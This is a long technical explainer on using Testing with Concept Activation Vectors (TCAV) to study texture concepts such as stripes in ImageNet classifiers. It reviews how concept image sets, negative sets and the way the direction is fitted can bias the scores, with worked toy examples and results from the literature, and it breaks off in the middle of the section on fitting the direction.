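# Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) and its limits for texture concepts in image classifiers

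## Image classifiers, concepts and textures

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) is a method for finding out whether something a person can name, such as stripes, affects an image classifier's predictions. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, with an example that many later accounts repeat. They found that stripes raise a classifier's score for "zebra", even though nobody gave it "striped" as a label during training. *FastCAV* (2025), which presents a faster way of computing concept activation vectors, reports the same result.

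Stripes are a texture, a pattern that repeats across a surface, so TCAV's best-known success concerns a texture. However, one success with a bold, high-contrast pattern does not show how well the method works for textures in general. Judging that requires some understanding of how a classifier represents an image and what makes a pattern a texture.

### From pixels to logits

An image classifier receives a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. At a common input size of 224 by 224 pixels, a photograph has 150,528 numbers. The classifier uses them to compute one score per class. Most of the classifiers in the TCAV literature are convolutional neural networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs from the web. Its most widely used version has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images.

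A convolutional network processes a picture in layers. In a convolutional layer, a small filter slides over the picture and produces one number at each position, which is high where the patch under the filter resembles the pattern it detects. The filter's weights are the same at every position, so a filter that detects a dark-to-light edge can detect it anywhere in the picture. Each layer has many filters, and the grid of numbers from one filter is called a channel. The next layer slides its own filters over those channels, so it can respond to combinations such as edges that meet or run parallel. In *Deep filter banks for texture recognition, description, and segmentation*, Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues (2015) describe a layer's output as a field with a width, a height and a number of channels, and note that the resolution falls from layer to layer while the number of channels grows.

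The numbers in that field are the layer's activations. In ResNet-50, a standard network with 50 layers, the last convolutional layer has 7 by 7 positions and 2,048 channels, or 100,352 activations per image. The positions correspond roughly to 49 squares laid over the photograph, each with 2,048 activations. The region of the photograph that influences one position can be far larger than its square, as Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) point out in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*.

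ResNet-50 then averages each channel over the 49 positions, which leaves 2,048 numbers, and computes a weighted sum of them for every class. Apart from a constant, the score for class *k* is

logit(*k*) = Σ over channels *c* of *w*(*k*, *c*) × [average over positions *p* of *a*(*p*, *c*)]

where *a*(*p*, *c*) is the activation of channel *c* at position *p* and *w*(*k*, *c*) is the weight that links the channel to the class. This raw score is the logit. A final function, softmax, converts the 1,000 logits into probabilities that add up to one. The averaging discards location: a strong response in the top left corner of the grid adds exactly as much to the logit as an equally strong response at the bottom right. Before that step, the activations still record where each response occurred.

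### Gradients and linear classifiers

TCAV combines two pieces of standard mathematics, the gradient and the rate of change along a direction. The gradient is a list of rates, each giving the change in a calculation's output per unit of change in one of its inputs. If raising one activation by 0.01 raises the zebra logit by 0.03, the rate for that activation is 3. The rate along a direction in which many activations change together is the sum of their separate rates, each multiplied by the amount its activation moves.

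Gradients describe only small changes. A neural network is a curved function, and the gradient approximates it with the flat surface that touches it at one point, much as a map treats a small patch of the Earth as a plane. The approximation is good close to that point but isn't guaranteed to be accurate further away.

A linear classifier sorts items into two groups. It multiplies each number describing an item by a weight, adds the products, and assigns the item to a group based on whether the total exceeds a threshold. The boundary between the groups is a straight line when each item has two numbers, and the flat equivalent in a higher-dimensional space when each has 100,352. The weights give a direction in that space, at right angles to the boundary and pointing towards one of the groups. TCAV takes its concept direction from these weights.

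### What a saliency map leaves open

Before TCAV, the usual way to explain an image classifier's prediction was a saliency map. The simplest kind shows the gradient of the class logit with respect to each pixel, with bright spots where a small change would affect the logit most. Such a map can show where in a photograph the prediction is sensitive, but not which property of that region matters. If the map for a zebra photograph is bright along the animal's flank, the cause could be the stripes, the black-and-white colouring or the curve of the belly, because the same pixels carry all three.

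Kim and colleagues list two further limits of saliency maps. Each map covers one picture, so anyone who wants to know how the classifier recognises zebras in general has to look through many maps. Users also cannot choose which concept a map highlights. If a cat's ears are brighter in one map than in another, it is hard to tell how much ears matter to the prediction "cat". Mucsányi and colleagues say that, for a photograph of someone at a cash machine, people would prefer to ask whether the person or the machine mattered, which mattered more, and whether the answer holds for other predictions of the same class.

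To measure how much people can learn from such maps, Kim and colleagues made a training set of pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, with a caption written into each picture. They trained four networks on versions of the set that differed in how often the caption was wrong. Testing each network on pictures without captions then showed approximately whether it depended more on the picture or the caption. Fifty crowd workers looked at saliency maps from two methods and rated how important the picture and the caption had been to the network. The workers correctly identified the more important of the two 52 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. They saw no TCAV scores, so the experiment is evidence against those two kinds of map but does not show that people would do better with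 TCAV.

### TCAV's aims and its four steps

Kim and colleagues designed TCAV with four aims. It should need little or no expertise in machine learning and work for any concept the user can illustrate, including one that played no part in training. It should also work without retraining or changing the network, and give one number for a whole class of images. The user therefore supplies only pictures, and the rest of the method runs inside a network that is already trained.

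To apply TCAV, an analyst collects a concept set, for instance photographs of striped things, and a negative set, usually random photographs. The analyst runs both sets through the network up to a chosen layer and trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart. The classifier's weights give the concept activation vector (CAV), a direction that points from the activations of the random photographs towards those of the striped ones. For each photograph of a zebra, the analyst then computes the conceptual sensitivity, which is the rate at which the zebra logit changes as the activations move along the CAV. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which this rate is positive. The analyst also runs a significance test, because even a meaningless collection of pictures yields a CAV.

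TCAV represents a concept across a whole layer. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) distinguishes such methods from those that look for a concept in a single neuron or filter. A network may have no single neuron that detects stripes and still separate striped pictures from others using a combination of many channels.

The accuracy of the linear classifier indicates how well a layer encodes the concept, while the TCAV score concerns the concept's contribution to a class. The two are easy to confuse, and *Concept activation vectors* (2025) also distinguishes them. A network could encode stripes very clearly without using them to classify an image as "fire engine". The label on a concept set also does not guarantee the meaning of the CAV's direction. According to *Explaining Explainability* (2024), a CAV can mix several concepts, and it can depend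 on where in the picture the concept appears. This dependence on position is awkward for textures, which do not belong to any particular part of a picture.

### What counts as a texture

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) defines a texture as an image region whose statistics are "spatially stationary", meaning that any reasonably large piece of the region contains much the same mixture of colours, edges and spacings as any other. The definition covers textures that repeat regularly, such as wallpaper, those with random details, such as fur, and those in between, such as pebbles. Many bottles side by side also make a texture, although a single bottle is an object, because any part of the row looks much like any other.

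Unlike texture, shape depends on how contours are arranged, so moving them destroys it. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, count both the outline of an object and the form of its parts as shape, and treat colour separately. The two titles contradict each other on how much classifiers rely on texture, not on what texture is. On a zebra, the outline of the body and the form of a hoof or an ear are shape, and the pattern of the coat is texture.

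Cutting a picture into squares and shuffling them shows the difference between shape and texture. Burgert and colleagues did this to 800 ImageNet pictures with a six-by-six grid. Their combined measure of shape fell to about 18 per cent of its original value, while their measure of texture stayed at 100 per cent. The texture result is less impressive than it looks, because the measure registers local contrast and fine detail and would barely change if a broad stripe were cut in half.

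Definitions of texture also differ on scale. Burgert and colleagues define texture by repetitive patterns, rapid local variation and fine surface detail, which fits fur better than a row of bottles. The elements of a texture also have shapes. *Describing Textures using Natural Language* (Wu, Timm and Maji, 2020) characterises textures by attributes that include the colour, shape and periodicity of their elements; "dotted" and "striped", for example, differ in the shape of the element. A workable definition is therefore that a texture is a visual pattern defined by what repeats across a surface, not by the outline or position of an object.

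This definition leads to a practical rule that predates deep learning. Cimpoi and colleagues explain in their 2015 paper that distant parts of a texture usually vary independently, so one can average local measurements over a large enough sample and ignore their order. ResNet-50 does this when it averages over 49 positions. The original version of TCAV instead turns the whole grid into one long list, without averaging, and gives every channel a separate weight at every position.

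### Two meanings of "global"

"Global" has two meanings in this literature. A global visual feature is spread over much or all of an image, such as a texture that fills the frame or a yellow cast over the whole picture. A global explanation covers an entire class rather than a single prediction. TCAV gives this kind of explanation for any concept. For example, a score for the concept "ears" and the class "cat" summarizes all the cat photographs, although ears occupy a small part of each. How well these explanations work for concepts spread over a whole image needs examining.

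Not every texture is a global visual feature. A zebra's stripes cover only the zebra, which may fill the photograph or stand far off in the grass. In *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy of Visual Concepts in DNNs*, Cheng, Chu and colleagues (2021) tried to measure a separate property, the scale at which a network encodes a texture. They calculated how much more a pair of pixels added to the network's output together than the sum of their separate contributions, while varying how many other pixels were visible. On their account, effects that appear with only a few other pixels visible correspond to local textures, mostly simple distributions of colour, while effects that need most of the picture correspond to large-scale textures such as sky, ocean or grassland. In one of their examples, a photograph of a sea duck, removing either the water or the bird harms the classification.

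The evidence for the large-scale category is weaker than for the local one, partly because one of the main checks used pasted bird heads, which are shapes rather than textures. But the distinction is useful because it separates the area a texture covers from the amount of context a network needs to detect it. For example, a marble slab may fill the frame, but the network may still process it as thousands of small, similar patches.

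### The Describable Textures Dataset

Testing a texture concept requires pictures of it, and a common source is the Describable Textures Dataset (DTD). In *Describing Textures in the Wild*, Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues (2013) built it from 5,640 pictures, 120 for each of 47 English adjectives. They began with 98 texture words from an earlier psychological study, dropped words that have more to do with the form of a surface, such as "corrugated", and merged near-synonyms such as "coiled" and "spiraled". The vocabulary includes "striped", "dotted", "zigzagged" and "honeycombed", which Kim and colleagues also used as concepts in their TCAV experiments.

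Searches on Google and Flickr returned about 100,000 candidate pictures. Crowd workers removed poor-quality pictures and those not almost entirely filled by a texture, three annotators voted on the rest, and the researchers checked a shortlist by hand. Each picture has one key word, but others may also apply. A piece of marble, for example, can be veined, stratified and cracked at once. The same word can apply to different materials, since a leaf can be as veined as marble. For their 2015 paper, the researchers annotated 1,000 photographs of ten materials. Uncertainty about whether a given texture word applied fell by only 0.5 per cent on average when the material was known.

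Cimpoi and colleagues chose pictures filled with texture for the Describable Textures Dataset (DTD) so that they could study the naming of a texture without first having to find it in a scene. In 2015 they acknowledged that textures don't fill the image in most applications, and they added tests based on OpenSurfaces, a collection of ordinary scenes in which people had marked out the surfaces. Half of those marked regions were smaller in area than 64 by 64 pixels. A concept set drawn from DTD shows "striped" as stripes from edge to edge, whereas the stripes in a photograph of a zebra end at the animal's outline.

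## Concept image sets and attempts to replace them

TCAV defines a concept only by the photographs an analyst supplies, and the network never receives a label such as "striped". A linear classifier learns to separate these photographs from a set of negatives, so anything that the concept photographs share and the negatives lack can influence the resulting direction, whether or not the analyst intended it.

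In an early example, Kim and colleagues trained a CAV on photographs of chief executives and used it to rank pictures of stripes by how closely their activations matched it. The top three were all pinstripes, perhaps because executives wear suits and ties. Kim and colleagues suggested using such rankings to find biases in concept images. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson and colleagues found that their CAV for "hedge" was one of the three most similar to their CAV for "sidewalk", probably because many of the hedge photographs also show a path or a road.

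Artificial pictures make the problem easier to avoid than photographs of real surfaces, which rarely allow as much control. Nicolson and colleagues built a synthetic dataset, Elements, from coloured and patterned shapes. Every picture in its concept set for "red" contains four red objects whose shapes and patterns vary at random, so redness is the only thing the pictures reliably share. In the caption experiment described earlier, Kim and colleagues isolated the caption by shuffling all the other pixels in each picture. This removed the cabs and cucumbers but gave every picture a background of noise.

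### Where the concept images come from

Analysts mostly take concept images from a few sources. DTD supplies textures. Broden is larger, combining DTD with three other datasets, and has labels for more than 1,190 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, scenes and colours. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the most common source for methods of this kind. Broden's "striped" images come from DTD, so they are the same frame-filling photographs. The Flickr Material Database has 100 photographs for each of ten materials, such as foliage, metal and leather, with more varied lighting and surroundings than DTD. For other concepts, analysts can use image search, which covers almost any concept, but they have to do all the checking themselves.

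The source of the concept images can reverse a TCAV result. In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) computed TCAV scores for the class "dalmatian" with two near-synonymous concepts, "dotted" from DTD and "spotted" from an image search. The average scores over four classifiers, given in their supplement, are 0.17 for "dotted" and 0.94 for "spotted". An analyst with only the DTD photographs would conclude that dots count against a dalmatian, and one with only the search results that spots count strongly in its favour.

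Both conclusions could be correct for the images used to reach them. Evenly spaced printed dots differ from the irregular blotches on a dog, and a network may treat the two patterns differently. It would be a mistake to report either score as the result for dots in general.

### How many images

DTD has 120 pictures per word, but analysts who collect their own often use fewer. Kim and colleagues tested the class "dumbbell" with 30 pictures per concept from an image search, and the concept "arms" mattered more than the others they tried. This agreed with earlier work in which a picture generated to activate a network's dumbbell neuron as strongly as possible showed a dumbbell with an arm holding it. Thirty pictures were therefore enough to detect one strong association that people already suspected, but this is little evidence of how many a subtle texture would need.

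A larger set reduces the influence of accidents, such as four out of 30 striped photographs happening to show deckchairs. Astolfi and colleagues compared the CAVs from two non-overlapping subsets of pictures of the same concept and found that the CAVs became more alike as the subsets grew. However, a larger set doesn't reduce the influence of a property that all the pictures share, such as being close-ups.

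An analyst can sometimes edit the images so that they no longer all share a property. Nicolson and colleagues found that a CAV for skin photographs with dark borders depended mostly on the top edge of the image. They flipped the photographs at random, horizontally and vertically, and retrained the CAV. The linear classifier became more accurate, but the CAV still gave the edges unequal weight. Flipping works only for properties tied to a position or direction, so it doesn't help when the striped images are all close-ups.

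### Random negatives and relative sets

The negative examples determine what the concept is contrasted with. *Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) on Imagenet Dataset and GoogleNet model*, a tutorial for the interpretability library Captum, shows the usual procedure. The user takes 120 striped photographs from DTD and 120 random ImageNet photographs, and keeps the random photographs separate from the concept images and the zebra test images. The tutorial repeats the procedure with several random sets because the scores vary between sets.

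Random negatives are convenient because they require no judgement from the analyst and the same photographs can be used for any concept. A few will contain stripes, perhaps on a shirt or a fence, but in a set of 120 this should weaken the contrast only slightly. The bigger problem is that ordinary photographs differ from DTD photographs in many ways besides the lack of stripes.

Kim and colleagues also proposed an alternative, the relative CAV, whose negatives illustrate other named concepts. For "striped", the analyst can combine the dotted and meshed photographs into one negative set. They intended relative CAVs to distinguish related concepts, such as brown and black hair, whose ordinary CAVs often point in similar directions. Their zebra result compares "striped" with "zigzagged" and "dotted" in this way. Later descriptions of TCAV often present the zebra example with random negatives,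 so readers can easily miss that the original scores measured stripes relative to other textures.

### Stripes that fill the frame

Most ImageNet photographs, including those of zebras, show an object in a setting, while the stripes in DTD's photographs fill the frame. A direction from random photographs towards DTD's striped ones may therefore encode "close-up with no object" as well as "striped".

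The simplified example below uses invented numbers to show how this could affect a score. In it, a layer records only four properties, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the analyst computes the CAV by subtracting the average of the negatives from the average of the concept images.

| | Stripes | Dots | Mesh | Close-up, no object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped close-ups | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Random photographs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
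| Dotted and meshed close-ups | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| CAV: striped minus random | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| CAV: striped minus dotted and meshed | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

With random negatives, half of the CAV reflects framing. Suppose one unit of stripes raises the zebra logit by 2, and one unit of "close-up, no object" lowers it by 3, because a picture without a head or legs is poor evidence for a zebra. The conceptual sensitivity is then 2 − 3 = −1, and TCAV would indicate that "striped" counts against "zebra" even though stripes raise the zebra logit. Conversely, if a class consists mostly of close-ups, as "honeycomb" or "stone wall" might, framing could raise the logit and give almost any DTD texture a high score.

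With dotted and meshed close-ups as negatives, the close-up framing cancels out because both groups share it. If dots and mesh don't affect the zebra logit, the sensitivity is 2, which is the effect of stripes alone. In a real layer, properties overlap, and the cancellation depends on how well the two sets of photographs match. If DTD's dotted pictures were brighter or more colourful than its striped ones, those differences would enter the direction.

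Relative sets also change what the score measures, because the second CAV in the table points away from dots and mesh as well as towards stripes. Suppose that stripes and mesh have no effect on some class, and one unit of dots lowers the logit by 2. The sensitivity to the relative "striped" CAV would be −0.5 × −2 = 1, so "striped" would receive a positive score only because dots lower the logit. A relative score therefore supports the claim "stripes more than dots or mesh", which is weaker than the claim "stripes matter". The two kinds of negatives have different weaknesses, so testing with both is more informative than testing with either alone.

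For zebras, the available evidence suggests that framing doesn't explain the result. The Captum tutorial tests 50 zebra photographs on GoogLeNet, an older convolutional network, at three layers. With random negatives, the scores for "striped" are between 0.98 and 1. When zigzagged and dotted photographs replace the random ones, "striped" still scores far above the other two textures at all three layers. If the first result had come from the close-up component alone, it should have disappeared in the second test, where the striped, zigzagged and dotted photographs are all close-ups.

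That reassurance covers only one bold pattern and one class. For dalmatians, DTD's "dotted" could have scored so low partly because its CAV has a close-up component, but also because printed dots differ from a dog's spots. Neither the zebra scores nor the dalmatian scores isolate the effect of framing. A direct test would be to train CAVs for DTD textures unrelated to zebras, each against random photographs, and check whether their zebra scores all shift in the same direction.

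The linear classifier's accuracy can't show whether it has learned the intended concept either. In *Explaining Explainability*, the classifiers separated striped photographs from random ones with over 96 per cent accuracy at every layer tested in a ResNet-50, but a classifier that had learned only to recognise close-ups could also do well at that task.

### The same concept from two datasets

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested more systematically whether two collections of images give the same CAV for a concept. They used a ResNet-18 that classifies photographs into 365 types of scene. The concept images came from two parts of Broden, ADE20K (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). For each of 32 concepts that were not too rare, they trained one CAV on each dataset.

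The linear classifiers worked well, averaging 92 per cent for ADE20K and 88 per cent for Pascal on a scale where guessing gives 50 per cent and perfect ranking gives 100. The researchers then compared the two CAVs for each concept by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. The average was below 0.1 (the paper gives both 0.078 and 0.087). "Ceiling" reached 0.27, while "bag" had 0.01 and "rock" −0.02. Two random directions in a space of 512 dimensions, the number of channels in ResNet-18's final layers, typically have a cosine about 0.04 away from zero.

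They suspect the cause is a difference in what the datasets contain. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12 per cent of Pascal's images and 0.5 per cent of ADE20K's. The problem also affects Network Dissection, an older method for labelling individual neurons. When they applied it with each dataset, 60 of 123 neurons received very different labels. One was labelled "pool table" using ADE20K and "horse" using Pascal.

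The cosine result is striking, but some of the gap may come from fitting the classifiers and not from the datasets, since two linear classifiers can differ when trained on different samples from the same collection. Splitting ADE20K in half and comparing the CAVs from each half would show how much. The experiment also compared directions, not TCAV scores, and two very different directions can both raise the same logit. All 32 concepts were objects or parts of objects, so Ramaswamy and colleagues' experiment doesn't show how well textures transfer between collections. Textures in DTD might transfer better because they fill the frame and don't come with a typical setting, or the dalmatian scores might be representative.

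They advise choosing concept images that resemble the network's training data. For an ImageNet classifier, this favors photographs of striped things in ordinary surroundings over DTD. But such photographs also bring in the shirts, awnings and animals that tend to be striped, whereas DTD spreads each pattern over many materials. Matching the negatives to the concept images, as a relative set does, deals with the framing while keeping that variety.

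Ramaswamy and colleagues raised a second concern about the concepts themselves. An explanation such as "the network recognises a bathroom by its toilet and shower" relies on toilets and showers being easier to recognise than bathrooms. The researchers trained linear classifiers for Broden's concepts on the features of a ResNet-18 and measured average precision, adjusted so that rare and common concepts are comparable. The median concept scored 7.6 per cent, against 37.5 per cent for the median scene class. All five concepts that another method used to explain "bathroom" were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. They recommend using only concepts that a network learns more easily than the class being explained. "Striped" would probably meet this standard, given the accuracies above, but many of the subtler DTD words might not.

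People can also disagree with a dataset's labels for a picture. In the same study, crowd workers checking photographs found about 72 per cent of the labelled concepts present when they had eight concepts to check, and 57 per cent when they had 32. A concept label is therefore an imperfect guide to what a reader of the explanation will see.

### Negatives in a melanoma study

The choice of negatives can matter as much as the choice of concept images, as a medical example from Nicolson and colleagues shows. They adapted a ResNet-50 to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs of skin lesions. They then trained CAVs for 12 features that dermatologists look for, such as irregular streaks, using 70 expert-labelled images per concept.

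With random skin photographs as negatives, the linear classifiers were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate, where chance is 50 per cent. When Nicolson and colleagues instead used photographs that experts had marked as lacking the feature, accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 per cent. Classifiers for three simple features that might mislead the network (dark corners, dark borders and a ruler in the picture) reached 80 to 90 per cent.

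The "absent" negatives improved accuracy, but with them, the CAVs for concepts with opposite meanings were often the most similar. For example, the CAV for regular vascular structures had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the one for irregular vascular structures, and zero or less with every other concept. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the shared negatives were responsible, since both CAVs point away from the same "absent" photographs. The pattern disappeared when they used random negatives.

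A second possible explanation is that contrasting either regular or irregular vascular structures with photographs that lack both produces a CAV for visible blood vessels of any kind. Under either explanation, the CAV doesn't represent the concept it is named after. A relative CAV, trained on regular examples against irregular ones, would remove the shared component, but it could work only if the network distinguishes the two.

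The TCAV scores did not reveal these problems. They were similar with both sets of negatives and mostly consistent across layers, and irregular features scored highly for malignant lesions, as a dermatologist would expect. Nicolson and colleagues nevertheless concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could produce meaningful scores. A plausible result is weak evidence that the concept images were adequate, because the analyst usually chose the concept for its plausibility.

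### Directions from text

Collecting and checking photographs takes time, so several groups have looked for ways to avoid it. One approach starts from words and uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned from captioned pictures to represent images and text in the same space. In that space, the word "striped" lies close to striped pictures. As Astolfi and colleagues describe it, Text2Concept, published by Moayeri and colleagues in 2023, trains a linear layer that converts CLIP's representations into the activations of a chosen layer in the classifier. An analyst can then turn a phrase into a CAV without concept photographs. LG-CAV, published by Huang and colleagues in 2024, builds on the same idea and adds components to improve the CAVs.

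This moves the problem to CLIP's training data. CLIP's representation of "striped" comes from the captioned pictures OpenAI trained it on, and an analyst can't look through those as they could 120 files in a folder. If people who write "striped" in a caption are mostly describing clothes, the CAV may lean towards clothes. Converting CLIP's representation into the classifier's activations adds another source of error. Text does have one advantage for textures, because a word doesn't commit the analyst to frame-filling close-ups, but an experiment would have to show whether the resulting direction is any less tied to framing.

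### Directions from generated images

The other approach still uses concept images but makes them with an image generator. In 2025, Campi and colleagues tried this with both off-the-shelf generators and generators they had fine-tuned on a few real examples. According to Astolfi and colleagues, whose group overlaps with Campi's, CAVs from synthetic images matched those from real images less well for complex concepts such as three-dimensional objects, and some of the generated images contained artefacts. That would suggest that textures are among the easier cases.

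Astolfi and colleagues tested the approach on a larger scale. They chose 41 concepts with 3,860 real photographs: 13 patterns from DTD, ten materials from the Flickr Material Database, ten categories from ImageNet such as "steeple" and "feline", and eight concepts from image searches. For each concept, three generators (Flux 1.1 Schnell, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and GPT-Image-1) made 200 pictures from a standard prompt. The researchers used the real and synthetic pictures to compute CAVs in the last two convolutional layers of four ImageNet classifiers: VGG-16, ResNet-50-V2, Inception-V3 and ConvNeXt. Each concept had one relevant class, such as "zebra" for "striped". Most of the main results use Visual-TCAV, a variant of TCAV that also measures the size of a concept's influence.

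The average cosine similarity between real and synthetic CAVs was 0.54 for both Flux and GPT-Image-1 and 0.59 for Stable Diffusion, with wide variation between concepts. Astolfi and colleagues call this partial alignment. Ramaswamy and colleagues found a much lower similarity, below 0.1, for two real datasets, but the experiments aren't comparable. Astolfi and colleagues used the same negatives for the real and synthetic CAVs, which gives the two CAVs a common component, as in the melanoma study. They also computed the CAVs by subtracting averages, which tends to be more stable than training a classifier. The higher similarity is therefore no reason to prefer generated images to a second set of photographs.

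The synthetic sets were also more uniform. At every subset size tested, two CAVs from separate synthetic subsets resembled each other more than two CAVs from real subsets. CLIP similarity, which was measured without the classifiers, showed the same pattern. Real photographs of a concept had an average similarity of 0.74 to one another, while synthetic ones had between 0.86 and 0.91. The average similarity between real and synthetic pictures was 0.67 to 0.71, only slightly lower than among real photographs. On this evidence, the main defect of the synthetic pictures is a lack of variety. This can mislead an analyst, because repeated CAVs that agree with each other look reliable, and a uniform set will produce that agreement even if it covers only one kind of stripe.

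Replacing real pictures with synthetic ones also changed the measured importance of concepts. The average difference was about 0.04 on Visual-TCAV's scale, which is substantial because the real concepts in the supplement have an average importance of only 0.07.

In a final test, Astolfi and colleagues had GPT-Image-1 remove the concept from the class photographs, for instance by taking the grass out of a picture of a golf ball. If a CAV captures the concept, its importance score should then fall. The average drop was 0.031 for CAVs from real photographs and 0.013 to 0.016 for CAVs from synthetic images. Astolfi and colleagues take this as evidence that synthetic concepts don't capture the same meaning, but the synthetic CAVs also started from lower scores. As a percentage of the average scores in the supplement, the drop is about 44 per cent for real CAVs and 37 to 41 per cent for synthetic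 ones, so the removal test adds little to the earlier finding that synthetic images give lower importance scores.

The editing seems to have worked reasonably well, since larger drops in importance tended to come with larger drops in the classifier's probability for the class (rank correlation 0.66). But an editor that removes a zebra's stripes may also change other things about the animal, and those changes would affect both measures.

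### Do generated textures fare worse than generated objects?

Astolfi and colleagues labelled 25 of their concepts as textures and 16 as objects. The table below gives averages for each group, calculated from the rows of the supplement's tables, for both pooled and flattened CAVs. Pooled CAVs are computed after averaging each channel over all positions, while flattened CAVs are the kind used in the original method. The last two rows give the average difference between the TCAV scores from real and synthetic pictures.

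| Measure | Concepts | Flux 1.1 | GPT-Image-1 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with real, pooled CAVs | Textures | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| | Objects | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Cosine with real, flattened CAVs | Textures | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| | Objects | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Difference in TCAV score | Textures | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| | Objects | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The directions show no consistent disadvantage for textures. Objects do slightly better with Flux and Stable Diffusion, and textures do better with GPT-Image-1. These gaps are small compared with the differences between concepts in the same group. With Flux and pooled CAVs, for example, the cosine is 0.81 for "waffled" and 0.22 for "chequered". The grouping is debatable, since "grass" and "cast iron" count as objects. Moving both to the textures makes textures look somewhat worse with Flux and Stable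 Diffusion, but they stay marginally ahead with GPT-Image-1.

The TCAV scores are less favourable. With all three generators, replacing the real pictures with generated ones changed the scores of textures more than those of objects. "Woven" is the most extreme case. For the class "overskirt", its score was 0.05 with DTD photographs, 0.63 with Flux, 0.61 with GPT-Image-1 and 0.05 with Stable Diffusion. A texture word can apply to several materials, and the generators may have depicted different ones. Some of the difference between textures and objects arises because several objects, such as "steeple" and "guitarist", score close to 1 and have little room to rise. The scores also vary a great deal between classifiers and layers, so the difference is a reason for caution about generated textures but not a firm result.

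Even for stripes and zebras, the TCAV score varied with the source of the concept images. It was 0.93 with real photographs, 0.99 with images from Flux and 0.90 with images from GPT-Image-1, but only 0.62 with images from Stable Diffusion.

The results also differed between the two sources of texture. With pooled CAVs, the 13 DTD patterns had average cosines of 0.53 for Flux, 0.59 for GPT-Image-1 and 0.62 for Stable Diffusion, while the ten materials from the Flickr Material Database had 0.54, 0.50 and 0.50. With flattened CAVs, the DTD patterns scored higher for all three generators. Materials may be harder to depict than patterns, or the prompt may have contributed to the difference. The standard texture prompt specified a close-up in which the concept should "fill the frame or dominate the image", which fits DTD's photographs well and the more varied material photographs less well. Some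 of the agreement between real and synthetic DTD textures may therefore come from framing, in which case the generated images have reproduced the close-up confound along with the pattern.

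## Fitting the concept direction

TCAV turns the two sets of images into a direction in one layer's activations. The way an analyst fits that direction can reverse the result, even when nothing is wrong with the images.

### From two sets of images to a vector

The analyst runs every image *x* from the concept set *P* and the negative set *N* through the network up to a chosen layer *l*. A convolutional layer outputs a grid of *H* by *W* positions with *C* channels at each. Kim and colleagues flatten this grid into one list, **a**(*x*), with *m* = *H* × *W* × *C* entries.

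A linear classifier then learns a list of weights **u**, one per activation, and a constant *b*, so that as far as possible

**u** · **a**(*x*) + *b* > 0 for images in *P*, and **u** · **a**(*x*) + *b* < 0 for images in *N*.

The dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. As in any linear classifier, **u** points at right angles to the boundary, a direction called the boundary's normal. Dividing **u** by its own length gives the CAV:

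**v** = **u** / ‖**u**‖

The conceptual sensitivity for image *x* is **g**(*x*) · **v**, where **g**(*x*) is the gradient of a class logit with respect to the layer's activations and **v** is the CAV. Every CAV has length 1, so sensitivities to different concepts are measured for steps of the same size.

The classifier is usually a linear support vector machine (SVM), which places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest images on either side, or a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that an image belongs to *P*. Both methods fit weights to separate the two sets, but TCAV needs the change in activations caused by adding the concept to an image, which is slightly different.

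### Why a good separator can be a poor concept direction

A layer with two units is enough to show the difference. Suppose unit 1 responds to stripes and to the picture's contrast, while unit 2 responds only to contrast. Contrast is unrelated to the concept, so here it is noise that both units share. The numbers below are invented.

| Image | Contrast | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1 − unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
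| Striped | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Striped | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Not striped | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Not striped | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Unit 1 can't separate the groups by itself, because one striped image and one unstriped image both have the value 2. Subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 removes the effect of contrast and separates the groups perfectly, so the classifier's normal is (1, −1)/√2. But adding stripes to a picture without changing its contrast raises unit 1 and doesn't change unit 2, so the concept's direction is (1, 0). The two directions are 45 degrees apart.

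Suppose the gradient of the zebra logit is (0.5, 1), so increasing either unit's activation raises the logit. The conceptual sensitivity is (0.5 − 1)/√2, or about −0.35, along the classifier's normal, but +0.5 along the concept's own direction. TCAV would therefore count stripes as evidence against "zebra", even though adding stripes raises the zebra logit. The classifier correctly gave unit 2 a negative weight because unit 2 helps to cancel the noise, but TCAV treated that weight as part of the concept.

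The tilt of the normal depends on how much of the noise the units share. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for the two-unit case. In this example, the weight of unit 2 relative to unit 1 is the negative of the shared noise variance divided by the total noise variance in unit 2. If each unit also has noise of its own with the same variance as the shared noise, the direction becomes (1, −0.5). With the same gradient, the sensitivity is then zero, and stripes would seem not to matter.

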